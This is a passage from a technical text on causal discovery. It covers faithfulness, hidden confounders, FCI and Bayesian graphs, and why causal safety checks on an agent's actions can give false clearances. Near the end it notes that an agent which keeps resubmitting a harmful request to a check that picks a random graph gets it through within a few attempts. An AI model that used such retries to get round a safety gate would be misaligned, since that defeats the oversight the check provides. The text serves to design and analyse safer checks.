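Their example concerns smoking. X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z stands for all common causes of the two, which nobody has recorded:

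- X = aZ + noise
- Y = bX + cZ + noise

All three variables are scaled to variance 1, so the correlation between X and Y is b + ac. With a = 0.9, c = −0.8 and b = 0.72, the correlation is exactly zero, even though smoking has a large effect on disease. In the server room, unrecorded hot weather hid the effect of cooling in the same way.

Suppose we know that X happens before Y, so Y cannot cause X. If X and Y are correlated, hidden causes might explain the correlation, so the procedure should return "no conclusion" about whether X causes Y. If they are uncorrelated, the faithfulness assumption rules out effects that cancel, so the procedure returns "no effect". Its only definite answer is therefore "no effect", which is also the answer that would lead a safety check to allow an action.

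The procedure is pointwise consistent, meaning that for any one distribution that satisfies faithfulness, the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero as the sample grows. But the sample size needed depends on the distribution, which the analyst doesn't know. Uniform consistency is stronger because it guarantees that a single sample size makes the probability of a wrong answer small for every distribution the assumptions allow.

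Robins and colleagues proved that if Z is hidden, no test of the effect can be uniformly consistent, apart from trivial tests that never settle on an answer. The example illustrates the idea behind the proof. If b is 0.73, the correlation is 0.01 and takes about 78,000 records to detect. If b is 0.721, detecting the correlation takes about 7.8 million records. The effect of smoking hardly changes, but the data look more and more like data from a world in which smoking is harmless. For any sample size, some value of b makes the two worlds practically indistinguishable, and a method that correctly answers "no effect" in the harmless world will then give the same answer in the other.

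The proof does not depend on the kind of method, so it covers Bayesian tests and score-based methods as well as PC. In linear models with Gaussian noise, recording more variables does not help as long as hidden common causes remain possible. No confidence interval can keep its stated coverage in every allowed case and also eventually exclude the false values.

If the time order is unknown, the impossibility holds even without hidden causes. For example, as the direct coefficient approaches 2, the difference in fit between the two server room graphs shrinks to zero, but cooling has an effect of −2 in one and no effect in the other.

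The difficulty is specific to causal questions. Uniformly consistent tests exist for correlations, and for the effect in the smoking example if Z is recorded, takes a limited number of values, and precedes X. Such tests also exist for randomised experiments, because randomisation stops hidden causes from influencing X.

A Bayesian can reply that the worst case is too pessimistic. As the sample grows, the distributions that cause trouble lie closer to exact cancellation, so a fixed, smooth prior gives them less weight. Robins and colleagues accept this but show that the result depends on the prior. If the analyst's prior probability of no hidden confounding is very low relative to the sample size, the Bayesian test is inconclusive whatever the data. Likewise, in a regulated system, a prior that reflects how operators tune controllers would put much of its weight near the cancellation, where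 more data helps least.

### How often a dependence is too weak to see

One way to restore uniform consistency is to assume that near-cancellations do not occur. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2003) defines a version of this assumption, λ-strong faithfulness, for linear systems with Gaussian noise. If the graph does not d-separate two variables given a set S, their partial correlation given S must be larger than λ in absolute value. With λ = 0, this is ordinary faithfulness.

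If the assumption holds for a fixed λ above zero, however small, methods such as PC are uniformly consistent. The same is true with hidden common causes if the method allows for them, as FCI does. The original server room satisfies the assumption for every λ below 0.149, the correlation between cooling and temperature. With the stronger plant and a direct coefficient of 2.05, λ must be below 0.017.

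Zhang and Spirtes point out that for a given graph and a smooth prior over its coefficients, a small enough λ makes the assumption as probable as one likes. But a smaller λ requires more data. The sampling error of a correlation is roughly 1/√n, so λ must be at least of that order for PC to work with n records. With many variables, λ must be larger still, because PC runs more tests and any of them can go wrong.

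Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, calculated how demanding this is. They treat each coefficient as an axis running from −1 to 1, so that every possible system with a given graph is a point in a cube. Each independence that the graph does not imply corresponds to a surface in the cube. For a graph with arrows from X₁ to X₂, from X₂ to X₃ and from X₁ to X₃, one such surface is

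a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃ = 0,

where a₁₃ is the coefficient of the arrow from X₁ to X₃, and so on. On this surface the direct and indirect effects of X₁ on X₃ cancel.

λ-strong faithfulness excludes a layer of points around every surface, and these layers have volume even though the surfaces do not. Even the three-variable graph has six surfaces. Larger and denser graphs have many more, and their surfaces curve more, so the layers fill more of the cube.

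Uhler and colleagues derived a minimum for the excluded share for some families of graphs. For a tree with p variables, in which every variable except the root has exactly one direct cause, the minimum is 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1). For a single ring, like that of the server room, the exponent p − 1 is replaced by p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2. With ten variables and λ = 0.01, the minimum is about 9% for a tree and 37% for a ring. It is above 99.9% if one of the ten variables influences another through the other eight as parallel mediators.

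They also simulated random graphs with ten variables, each connected to two others on average, and drew the coefficients uniformly from −1 to 1. The table shows how many of these systems violated λ-strong faithfulness and how many records Fisher's test needs to detect a correlation of size λ in 80% of samples.

| λ | Records needed | Systems with a dependence weaker than λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 780 | nearly all |
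| 0.01 | about 78,000 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | about 7.8 million | about 70% |

About seven in ten of these fairly small systems have at least one real dependence that is too weak to detect reliably, even with 7.8 million records.

These figures overstate the problem because some coefficients drawn from −1 to 1 are close to zero, and a safety check may not need the arrows they belong to. Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations with every coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This helped a great deal for trees, in which no two paths can cancel. It helped less for single rings and made hardly any difference for graphs with many parallel mediators, where even strong effects can cancel along the many paths.

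PC also does not run every possible test, so it can succeed in some systems that violate the full assumption. But when Uhler and colleagues counted only dependences between directly connected variables, holding a limited number of other variables fixed, the share of problematic systems fell only slightly for ten-variable graphs.

The largest uncertainty is whether real coefficients resemble uniform draws. Near-violations would be more common if the coefficients were concentrated near zero, and less common if they were concentrated near −1 and 1. Regulation would probably make near-violations more common, because it moves the coefficients towards values at which effects cancel.

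### The same limit in neural methods

These calculations concern linear systems and methods based on partial correlations. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski et al., 2025) examines whether neural methods, which can fit nonlinear relationships, do better.

They generated data from random graphs in which a small, randomly initialised neural network computed each variable from its direct causes. No simple formula gives λ for nonlinear data, so they estimated it by computing partial rank correlations for every pair of variables and every conditioning set, then looking for the threshold that best separated pairs d-separated in the true graph from the rest. Among sparse graphs with six variables, about half of the systems were λ-strong-faithful for λ = 0.03, and about 20% for λ = 0.1. The share fell as the graphs became larger or denser.

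Next they built a discovery method that was too slow for practical use but removed most sources of error other than the limited sample. It trained a separate network for every variable and every possible set of direct causes, three times each. The networks had the same architecture as those that had generated the data. The method then scored all 29,281 possible acyclic graphs on the five variables, so it could not miss the best-scoring one.

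Olko and colleagues ran this method on 90 datasets. It succeeded on a dataset if it found the right Markov equivalence class, the set of all graphs that imply the same independences as the true one. It succeeded on 6 datasets with 80 records, 26 with 250, 34 with 2,500, and 35 with 8,000. Going from 2,500 to 8,000 records therefore added only one success, and the method still failed on 55 datasets. The method needed fewer records on average for datasets with a higher estimated λ. The datasets it solved only with 8,000 records all had an estimated λ below 0.05.

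A closer look at ten datasets showed that the errors came from the scoring, since the method searched perfectly. With 800 records, an average of 45.5 wrong graphs per dataset scored significantly better than the best graph in the true equivalence class. With 8,000 records the average was 1.3, but one dataset still had 11.

They also tested four practical neural methods, called DCDI, DiBS, BayesDAG and SDCD, tuning each on the same kinds of data. They measured the errors by structural Hamming distance, the number of edges to add, delete or reverse to get from the learned graph to the true one, and treated graphs in the same equivalence class as equal. Averages over 30 graphs of each size were as follows:

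| Method | 5 variables | 10 variables | 30 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiBS | 2.6 | 16.9 | 68.0 |
| BayesDAG | 3.9 | 18.3 | 51.7 |
| SDCD | 5.4 | 20.9 | 62.8 |
| DCDI | 5.7 | 16.9 | 45.9 |

More data helped these methods surprisingly little. On the ten-variable graphs, DCDI stopped improving at about 250 records and DiBS at about 800.

Olko and colleagues conclude that progress within the current approach faces fundamental limits and name faithfulness as the bottleneck. The evidence for a limit on small samples is strong, since even the exhaustive method failed on most five-variable graphs, but there is weaker evidence that near-violations of faithfulness are the main cause. Across 90 ten-variable systems with 8,000 records each, the rank correlation between the estimated λ and the average error was −0.46, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The estimate is also unreliable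 at the small values that matter most. Below 0.01, it varied by about 70% of its own value between samples from the same system.

The study used only observational data and one family of random graphs. A randomly initialised network may produce more weak effects than a designed system, or fewer cancellations than a regulated one.

### Weaker assumptions

λ-strong faithfulness excludes weak arrows as well as strong arrows whose effects cancel, although only the cancellations hide a large effect. Zhang and Spirtes therefore offer a weaker alternative, the k-constraint. It requires every partial correlation between two directly connected variables to be at least k times the coefficient of the arrow between them, with all variables scaled to variance 1. An arrow may then be as weak as it likes, but a small correlation has to mean a small direct effect.

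The original server room satisfies the k-constraint for every k up to one third. With the stronger plant and a direct coefficient of 2.05, k can be at most 0.024, because a standardised coefficient of 0.68 produces a correlation of only 0.017. The k-constraint is enough for uniform consistency if there are no hidden common causes and the method returns "no conclusion" whenever the arrows it uses to infer directions are too weak.

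A further relaxation, k-triangle faithfulness, imposes such a limit only within triangles, groups of three variables with an arrow between each pair. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (Wang, 2023) extends it beyond Gaussian distributions and uses it to prove uniform consistency for a modified discovery method. The drawback, as Uhler and colleagues note, is that the method must sometimes return "undecidable".

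Cancellations inside a triangle of variables can be undetectable. In *Detection of unfaithfulness and robust causal inference* (2008), Zhang and Spirtes separate the testable parts of faithfulness from the rest. When the log includes the sensor, the exact cancellation in the server room produces three independences, and any acyclic graph that implies all three also implies others that are false. A careful analyst could therefore discover that something is wrong. Without the sensor, load, cooling and temperature form a triangle, and their only independence is exactly what the false graph load → cooling ← temperature implies. k-triangle faithfulness assumes that this case does not occur, which is a poor assumption for a well-regulated room.

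In *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, Lin and Zhang (2018) object that the measure-zero argument gives no reason to prefer faithfulness to the infinitely many other assumptions that also fail only on a set of measure zero. They try to do without any assumption of this kind, and assume only the Markov condition and independent records from a single distribution. No method can then find the right equivalence class in every case, because different graphs can produce exactly the same distribution.

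They set the strongest standard that a method can still meet. It should converge to the truth for almost all systems, and for as many as possible, and its error probability should stay low under small changes in the distribution. They prove that some methods meet this standard, and that every such method fails wherever the true graph violates a condition called minimality. A graph is minimal if no other graph implies all the same independences plus at least one more, with all of them holding in the distribution.

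The server room with the sensor satisfies minimality even when the effects cancel exactly. Without the sensor it does not, because the false graph implies that load and temperature are independent, while the true graph implies no independence. Any method that meets Lin and Zhang's standard must therefore fail in that case. Their theorem is a good reason to design a method as if minimality held, since the alternative is to do worse elsewhere, but it is not evidence that minimality holds in a particular server room.

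### Knowing the order of events

The problem disappears if the log contains every relevant variable and their causal order is known. Uhler and colleagues explain that finding the arrows is then a standard statistical task of regressing each variable on all earlier ones and checking which coefficients differ from zero.

In the server room with the stronger plant, a regression of temperature on load, sensor and cooling gives coefficients near 2, 0 and −2. With 100 records, the standard errors are about 0.14, 0.14 and 0.10, so the direct effect of load is about 14 standard errors from zero. The regression can detect this effect even if load's total effect cancels, because it holds cooling fixed. PC deleted the edge between load and temperature because of a test that held nothing fixed, and using time order to direct the remaining edges could not restore it.

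The regression needs some independent variation in cooling. With the noise terms above, the plant often runs slightly harder or softer than the load would suggest, and these deviations separate the two effects. If the noise in sensor and cooling were only 1% as large as the variation in load, the standard error of the load coefficient with 1,000 records would be about 3.2, too large to reliably detect an effect of 2. A very precise controller can therefore make the direct effect undetectable with this method too, though the wide confidence interval would show the uncertainty.

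The assumption of linearity also matters. Robins and colleagues point out that when common causes are continuous or take very many values, uniformly consistent tests do not exist unless the analyst assumes something about the shape of the relationships, even if every common cause is recorded.

Timestamps often show the order, but not if the log stores hourly averages and the controller reacts within seconds. Some methods infer the order from other features of the data. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) reviews several, including LiNGAM, which uses non-Gaussian noise in linear systems, and methods that assume equal noise variances.

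The equal-variance assumption happens to be true in the server room. Load has the smallest variance, so the method puts it first. Once load is held fixed, sensor has the smallest remaining variance, and then cooling, which gives the correct order despite the cancellation. But Ni warns that such methods depend on the units of measurement. If the log recorded temperature in units of four degrees, temperature's variance would be 9/16, smaller than load's, and the method would put temperature first.

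Missing variables are a more serious problem. If the cooling power isn't logged, a regression of temperature on load and sensor reading gives coefficients of 2 and −2, as if a higher sensor reading cooled the room by itself. The predictions are right as long as the controller is running. But if a technician locks the plant, the model still predicts that each extra unit of load will raise the sensor reading and leave the temperature unchanged, when the room actually warms by 2 degrees per unit. If the sensor reading isn't logged either, a regression on load alone gives a coefficient of zero, and the learned graph has no arrow from load to temperature.

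Cooling is a mediator here, so leaving it out at least preserves the total effect of load under normal operation. An unrecorded common cause can distort even the total effect, and knowing the time order does not prevent this distortion.

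## Hidden common causes

The server room's power supply gives an example of this distortion. An agent plans to raise the power cap, the limit on the processors' power draw. A higher cap shrinks the stability margin, the gap between the room's power draw and the level at which the supply trips. In the past, skilled operators set the cap by hand and raised it only when conditions were good, for example when the grid was steady and the backup batteries were full. Good conditions also widen the margin. The log contains the cap and the margin, but nobody recorded the conditions.

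### The size of the bias

Let U stand for the conditions, T for the cap and Y for the stability margin, all measured as deviations from their normal level:

- U = N₁
- T = aU + N₂
- Y = bT + cU + N₃

The noise terms are independent with variance 1, and b is the causal effect that an effect check needs. A regression of Y on T estimates their covariance divided by the variance of T. The variance is a² + 1 and the covariance is b(a² + 1) + ac, so the slope is

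b + ac/(a² + 1).

The second term is the bias. It is zero only if the conditions do not affect the cap (a = 0) or do not directly affect the margin (c = 0).

Suppose b = −0.5, a = 1 and c = 2. Raising the cap by one unit then lowers the margin by 0.5, but the slope is −0.5 + 2/2 = +0.5. Consider an effect check that allows the action if the one-sided 95% lower bound on the change in the margin is above zero. The bound is about +0.41 with 500 records and about +0.49 with 50,000, so the check allows the agent to raise the cap in both cases. The bias doesn't depend on the number of records, so a longer log only makes the wrong sign look more certain.

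Such reversals also happen without linear equations. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of the patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Age also affects recovery, but the analyst has no record of the patients' ages. In one version, 37.5% of the patients on treatment 1 recover and none of those on treatment 0 do. Yet 40% of all patients would recover if everyone received treatment 0, compared with 30% if everyone received treatment 1.

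### Surplus arrows, wrong directions and wrong adjustment sets

When the log contains only cap and margin, a learned graph can at best contain the correct arrow, cap → margin. That graph shows no confounder to adjust for, so the effect check uses the unadjusted slope of +0.5.

Recording another variable can make the learned graph worse. Suppose the operators also raised the cap when electricity was cheap, and the log includes the price. The price affects the margin only through the cap. *A Full DAG Score-Based Algorithm for Learning Causal Bayesian Networks* (Gonzales and Valizadeh, 2024) proves that independences cannot distinguish this situation from one with no hidden cause and an extra arrow, price → margin. A method that assumes no hidden causes will therefore add that arrow.

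Adjusting for price makes the estimate worse, although it looks essential because the learned graph now shows price as a common cause of cap and margin. If a one-unit fall in the price raises the cap by one unit, and the price also has variance 1, the slope without adjustment is −0.5 + 2/3, or about +0.17. Holding the price fixed brings the slope back to +0.5, because it removes the harmless variation in the cap and leaves the variation that comes from the conditions. Someone who knew that the price affects the margin only through the cap could find the true effect from the same log. A one-unit fall in the price raises the cap by 1 and lowers the margin by 0.5, so the effect of the cap is −0.5. The learned graph rules out this calculation because its surplus arrow runs directly from price to margin.

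The directions of the arrows are also uncertain. Any two of price, cap and margin are now dependent, whether or not the analyst holds the third fixed, so a graph with the arrow margin → cap fits the log equally well. If the discovery method returns a graph with no path from the cap to the margin, a path check will allow any cap.

A hidden cause can also produce an arrow between variables that have no effect on each other. Suppose hot weather, which nobody records, makes the cooling plant work harder and also heats the backup batteries in the next room. The sensor reading influences the cooling power, and the charging current influences the battery temperature:

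sensor → cooling ← weather → battery temperature ← charging current.

Even if every independence test is right, PC finds colliders at both cooling and battery temperature, so it draws the edge between them in both directions. If the software resolves this conflict by keeping cooling → battery temperature, a path check that protects the batteries needlessly blocks actions on the cooling plant.

Score-based methods can add two extra arrows here. Gonzales and Valizadeh prove that, with enough data, the best-scoring graph has an arrow between cooling and battery temperature. If that arrow points to battery temperature, the graph must also have an arrow from the sensor to battery temperature, because holding cooling fixed makes the sensor reading and the weather dependent. With all coefficients equal to 1, an effect check that adjusts for the sensor estimates that one unit less cooling makes the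 batteries half a degree cooler. An agent trying to protect the batteries might then turn down the server room's cooling.

### What FCI can conclude

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) allows for hidden common causes. *A Logical Characterization of Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2012) describes it as one of the first algorithms that could, in the large-sample limit, validly infer causal relations despite hidden variables. Like PC, it begins by deleting the edges between variables that test as independent.

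As Park and Lee explain, each end of an edge in a partial ancestral graph has a tail, an arrowhead or a circle. On an edge between A and B, a tail at A means that A causes B, directly or through other variables. An arrowhead at A means that A does not cause B. A circle at A means that the independences are compatible with either possibility.

At first, both ends of every edge have a circle. FCI then looks for colliders using the same rule as PC, but it draws only the arrowheads at the collider and leaves the circles at the far ends. Finally, it applies further rules, some much like PC's, that replace a circle wherever only one mark is possible.

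In the battery example, three edges survive the tests. The collider at cooling puts arrowheads on both of its edges, and so does the collider at battery temperature. The result is

sensor ∘→ cooling ↔ battery temperature ←∘ charging current.

The double-headed arrow correctly shows that neither variable causes the other and that they share a hidden cause. For an action on variable A and a hazard variable H, the possible edges have these consequences:

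| Edge | Meaning | Path check |
|---|---|---|
| A → H | A causes H | Refuse |
| A ∘→ H | H does not cause A; A may cause H, share a hidden cause with it, or both | Refuse, since an effect is possible |
| A ∘–∘ H | Either may cause the other, or they may share a hidden cause | Refuse, since an effect is possible |
| A ↔ H | Neither causes the other; they share a hidden cause | Allow |
| A ←∘ H or A ← H | A does not cause H | Allow |

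If A and H share no edge, the check must also cover longer paths between them. Park and Lee call a path from A to H possibly directed if no edge on it has an arrowhead at the end nearer A or a tail at the end nearer H. If there is no such path and the independence tests are right, the action cannot affect the hazard.

A clearance therefore depends on the arrowheads. *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012) shows that the original FCI finds every arrowhead shared by all equivalent graphs when its tests are correct, but can miss shared tails. The paper supplies the missing rules for tails.

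An arrow A → H is not enough for an effect check, because A and H may also share a hidden common cause. Some arrows, which Park and Lee call visible, rule this out. In the simplest case, another variable has an edge with an arrowhead at A and no edge to H. Suppose the cap depends on both the electricity price and unrelated requests from the grid operator, and no hidden conditions exist. FCI then finds a collider at the cap and a visible arrow cap → margin. If hidden conditions do exist, conditioning on the cap makes price and margin dependent, so an edge joins them, and FCI leaves circles at both ends of the edge between cap and margin. The graph no longer supports the wrong estimate of +0.5, and a cautious check refuses the action. For larger graphs, *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* (2016) identifies which adjustment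 sets remain valid.

These conclusions assume that the tests give correct results, but in finite samples FCI draws many false double-headed arrows. Gonzales and Valizadeh added two hidden common causes to each of five standard test networks and generated 50 datasets for every setting. The table shows the average number of correct (out of two) and false double-headed arrows that FCI drew.

| Network | Recorded variables | Right / wrong, 5,000 records | Right / wrong, 100,000 records |
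|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 20 | 1.8 / 4.0 | 1.7 / 0.7 |
| Insurance | 27 | 1.9 / 8.9 | 1.8 / 8.2 |
| Water | 32 | 0.3 / 8.3 | 1.5 / 8.3 |
| Alarm | 37 | 1.5 / 4.7 | 1.7 / 2.4 |
| Barley | 48 | 1.6 / 20.7 | 1.8 / 13.7 |

The probabilities were chosen to make the hidden causes detectable, so hidden causes may be harder to detect in real logs. False double-headed arrows matter because a double-headed arrow is a reason to allow an action. A missed weak dependence creates a false collider in FCI, as in PC, and an edge with false colliders at both ends gets two arrowheads. If such an edge replaces a real causal arrow into the hazard variable, a path check allows the harmful action.

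Gonzales and Valizadeh's own algorithm reports fewer false hidden causes. With 100,000 records from the barley network, on average it found 0.96 of the two hidden causes and reported 0.08 false ones. But when a hidden cause and an extra arrow explain the data equally well, it chooses the extra arrow for simplicity. In the power cap example, that choice leads to the false clearance.

*LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (Que, Matsushima and Yamanishi, 2026) presents a method for locating hidden causes in nonlinear systems. For each pair of variables, the method compares how concisely the data can be described with an arrow in each direction, and flags a possible hidden cause if neither is clearly better. In graphs with five recorded variables and one hidden one, it found 35% to 50% of the truly confounded pairs, depending on the sample size. FCI marked at most 15% of them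 with a double-headed arrow. In a further test, only 15% to 32% of the pairs the new method flagged were truly confounded. For linear pairs without other recorded causes, the comparison was about as good as guessing.

### How a posterior can be confident and wrong

Bayesian causal discovery assigns a probability to every possible graph instead of choosing one. This looks useful for a safety check, which could refuse an action whenever the graph is too uncertain. If the assumptions hold, the probabilities can be very informative. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, *Bayesian causal discovery* (Lungu, Shaska and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the true graph has as many arrows as it can have without a loop, its probability approaches 1 exponentially fast as the data grow.

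Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova (2026), in *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?*, examine what happens when a hidden variable influences two recorded variables that have no arrow between them. They use a standard score for linear Gaussian systems, which behaves like the BIC in large samples. For a large number of records N, the score favours a false arrow between the two variables if their partial correlation ρ, given the recorded causes of the variable at the arrow's head, satisfies

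N × log(1/(1 − ρ²)) > log N.

The threshold is therefore about √(log N / N), where N is the number of records. It is 0.11 with 500 records, 0.041 with 5,000 and 0.015 with 50,000, so with a longer log, a weaker hidden cause can produce a false arrow. The arrow tends to point to the variable whose recorded causes explain more of its variation. People monitor hazard variables closely and so often record many of their causes, which means the false arrow may well point to the hazard and cause unnecessary refusals.

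Above the threshold, Ghosh and colleagues distinguish silent failures from noisy ones. In a silent failure, the posterior gives high probability to both the false arrow and the true arrows around it, so nothing looks wrong. In a noisy failure, the true arrows near the hidden cause have low probability, so the user at least has a warning.

Whether a hidden cause makes arrow directions look uncertain or certain depends on the colliders near it. Suppose load and cooling both influence temperature but not each other. Temperature is then a collider, which determines the direction of both arrows. If a hidden cause makes load and cooling dependent, the learned graph gains a false arrow between them, and the three variables form a triangle. All six possible orderings then fit equally well, and the probability of cooling → temperature falls to about one half. In other graphs, a false arrow can leave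 the existing colliders intact or create a new one, and the directions then look certain.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this on graphs with five variables, small enough for them to calculate every graph's probability exactly. They used 20 graphs for each of four cases and, for each graph, ten datasets of 5,000 records each. The arrows show how the average probabilities changed when the researchers added the hidden cause.

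| Colliders near the hidden cause | True arrows | False arrow | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present; the false arrow can preserve or add to them | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.02 → 0.83 | Silent |
| Present; the false arrow removes some in either direction | 0.85 → 0.62 | 0.08 → 0.61 | Noisy |
| Absent; the false arrow can create one | 0.54 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.89 | Silent |
| Absent; the false arrow cannot create one | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.03 → 0.69 | Noisy |

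In the third case, the hidden cause even raised the probability of the true arrows, so a user would have been more confident in a wrong graph.

The posterior can assign high probability to a wrong graph because it covers only graphs without hidden causes. If there is a hidden cause, the true graph has probability zero from the start, and the probabilities of the remaining graphs must still add up to 1. More data concentrates that probability on the graphs that best reproduce the effect of the hidden cause. A high probability therefore means that a graph is better than the other candidates, but all of them may be wrong.

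Ghosh and colleagues describe the highest-scoring graphs as the true graph plus one false arrow, or graphs equivalent to these. This probably understates how wrong the highest-scoring graphs are in large samples. In the battery example, where both confounded variables have other recorded causes, one extra arrow cannot reproduce all the dependences. Gonzales and Valizadeh prove this for categorical variables, but the same reasoning applies to linear Gaussian ones.

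### Recovering the hidden variable

A hidden variable can sometimes be recovered from its traces in the log. Suppose two gauges measure the conditions in the power cap example, each with independent noise of variance 1. Adding both readings to the regression lowers the slope from +0.5 to 0, which reduces the bias but does not remove it, because the gauges are inexact.

The correct effect can be recovered from the covariances, even though nobody recorded the conditions directly. The two gauges have a covariance of 1, which is the variance of the conditions. The covariance of a gauge with the cap is 1, so a = 1. Its covariance with the margin is 1.5, so b + c = 1.5. The covariance of the cap and the margin is 1, so 2b + c = 1. These last two equations give b = −0.5 and c = 2.

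*Efficient and Trustworthy Causal Discovery with Latent Variables and Complex Relations* (Li and Liu, 2025) presents a similar method that works without knowing in advance which variables serve as gauges or how many hidden variables exist. It requires linear relationships and non-Gaussian noise. With non-Gaussian noise, two uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent, and this extra information helps determine the structure. The method first works from effects back to causes to find variables that reveal a hidden cause, then from causes to effects to find the remaining arrows.

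Each hidden variable must have at least three neighbours in the graph, including at least two "pure children". A pure child has the hidden variable as its only direct cause, and none of its own descendants has more than one direct cause. The gauges meet this condition if nobody acts on their readings. But if the operators use a gauge to decide on the cap, the gauge influences the cap, which also has other causes. The gauge is then no longer a pure child, so the assumption can fail.

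Li and Liu tested the method on four graphs that satisfy the assumption. With 10,000 records, it recovered nearly all the arrows and always found the right number of hidden variables. The simulations used strong effects and extremely non-Gaussian noise, which favour the method.

The paper also proves that, under some weaker conditions and with unlimited data, the method raises an error if the assumption about pure children fails. A safety check could then refuse to act on the graph. The error signal was less reliable in practice. On two graphs that violate the assumption, each tested with ten samples of 10,000 records, the method raised the error in 8 samples for one graph and 7 for the other, and gave no warning in the remaining five.

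### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

If the log contains no suitable traces, the analyst can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the verdict. This replaces the assumption that no hidden cause exists with an explicit limit on how strong one can be, though it doesn't estimate the hidden cause itself.

Two numbers describe that strength. R₁ is the share of the cap's variance that the hidden cause accounts for. R₂ is its share of the variance that remains in the margin after a regression on the cap. If the hidden cause has variance 1, then a² = R₁ × Var(T) and c² × (1 − R₁) = R₂ × Var(Y given T). The bias is ac/Var(T), so its size is

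√(R₁R₂/(1 − R₁) × Var(Y given T)/Var(T)).

The analyst can calculate both variances from the log. In the example, the variance of the cap is 2 and the remaining variance of the margin is 3. The table shows the slope of +0.5 minus the resulting bias, assuming that the hidden cause makes the cap look safer than it is.

| R₁ | R₂ | Bias | Corrected effect | 95% lower bound, 500 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
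| 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.41 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.13 | +0.37 | +0.28 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.27 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| 33% | 33% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.87 | −0.37 | −0.46 |
| 50% | 67% | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.57 |

The last row describes the actual conditions in the example. But every row fits the recorded data equally well, so the log cannot show which one is correct.

A hidden cause that accounts for a third of the variance in both variables reduces the estimated effect to zero. To overturn the check's verdict, it only needs to reduce the lower bound to zero, which it does by accounting for 28% of each variance with 500 records or 33% with 50,000. A hundred times as much data therefore makes the verdict only slightly more robust, and no amount of data can raise this threshold above one third.

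A check can use this calculation by refusing an action unless the bound stays acceptable for every hidden cause up to a chosen strength. The check would still allow the agent to raise the cap with a limit of 20% for both shares, but not with a limit of 50%. Unless a randomised experiment on the cap is possible, the designer has to choose the limit from knowledge of the system. The influence of recorded variables can guide that choice. If none of them accounts for more than 5% of either variance, a hidden cause that accounts for a third may seem unlikely.

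That comparison is misleading when the log records people's deliberate decisions. Skilled operators may base the cap mostly on conditions that the log omits. If those conditions account for 80% of the cap's variance, they need to account for only about 4% of the margin's remaining variance to reduce the estimated effect to zero.

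## Graphs that the same data cannot tell apart

Data can leave the direction of some arrows undetermined even when every common cause is recorded. In the coolant system, a pump setting X affects the flow Y, which affects the pipe pressure Z. With unlimited data and no hidden causes, PC still returns the undirected graph X – Y – Z, because other graphs imply the same independences. A check on the flow then relies on an edge that may point towards the hazard variable or away from it.

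### What an equivalence class contains

Two acyclic graphs belong to the same Markov equivalence class if they imply the same independences. As Ni recounts, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed in 1990 that this is true exactly when the graphs have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. Two graphs have the same adjacencies if their edges join the same pairs of variables, regardless of direction. A collider A → B ← C is unshielded if no edge joins A and C.

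There are four ways to direct the two edges of X – Y – Z. One of them, X → Y ← Z, has an unshielded collider and implies that pump and pressure are independent, which is false. The other three imply only that pump and pressure are independent given the flow. If a regression of pressure on flow has the slope β, these graphs give the flow the following effects on the pressure:

| Graph | Effect of Y on Z |
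|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | β |
| X ← Y → Z | β |
| X ← Y ← Z | 0 |

More records make the estimate of β more precise, but they don't show which row is true.

A completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG) represents a class in one diagram. An edge has an arrow if it points the same way in every member of the class, and is undirected otherwise. The graph that PC found for the server room is a CPDAG with the arrows load → temperature ← cooling and the undirected edges load – sensor – cooling. The two undirected edges can be oriented in four ways, but the class has only three members because load → sensor ← cooling would be a new unshielded collider.

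A path check can use a CPDAG directly by treating undirected edges as open in both directions. In the server room, load, sensor and cooling all lead to temperature in every graph the CPDAG represents, so the missing directions do not change the result. An effect check is harder because it requires a number, which may differ between those graphs.

### Pick one, average, or take the worst

Suppose β is 0.2, the agent wants to raise the flow by 10 units, and the pressure must not rise by more than 1.5. The pressure will rise by 2 if the flow drives it and by 0 otherwise. The table shows how often three policies go wrong if each graph in the class is equally likely to be the true one and the estimate of β is exact.

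| Policy | Predicted rise | False clearances | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one member at random | 2 or 0 | 22% | 22% |
| Average over the members | 1.33 | 67% | 0% |
| Take the worst member | 2 | 0% | 33% |

A simulation check needs a fully directed graph, and some software will supply one, so it is easy to pick one member by accident. If the check picks a new member at random for every request, an agent that keeps resubmitting a harmful request gets it through within four attempts about 80% of the time.

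Averaging does worst here because its predicted rise of 1.33 is within the tolerance but is not the true rise in any graph. With a tolerance of 1, the same policy would refuse every time and make the same errors as the worst-member policy. It makes more sense to average the losses from mistakes than the predicted effects. With a two-thirds chance of harm, allowing the action is worthwhile only if a false refusal is more than twice as bad as a false clearance.

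Even then, the two-thirds is an assumption that comes from counting graphs. The flow drives the pressure in two of the three graphs only because the edge between pump and flow can then point either way. The data cannot correct these weights. Ni warns that a Bayesian method with carelessly chosen priors can prefer one member of a class over another, although this preference is not evidence of causal direction. A Bayesian average can at least include the disagreement between graphs as part of its variance. In this example, that part has a standard deviation of 0.94, however long the log is.

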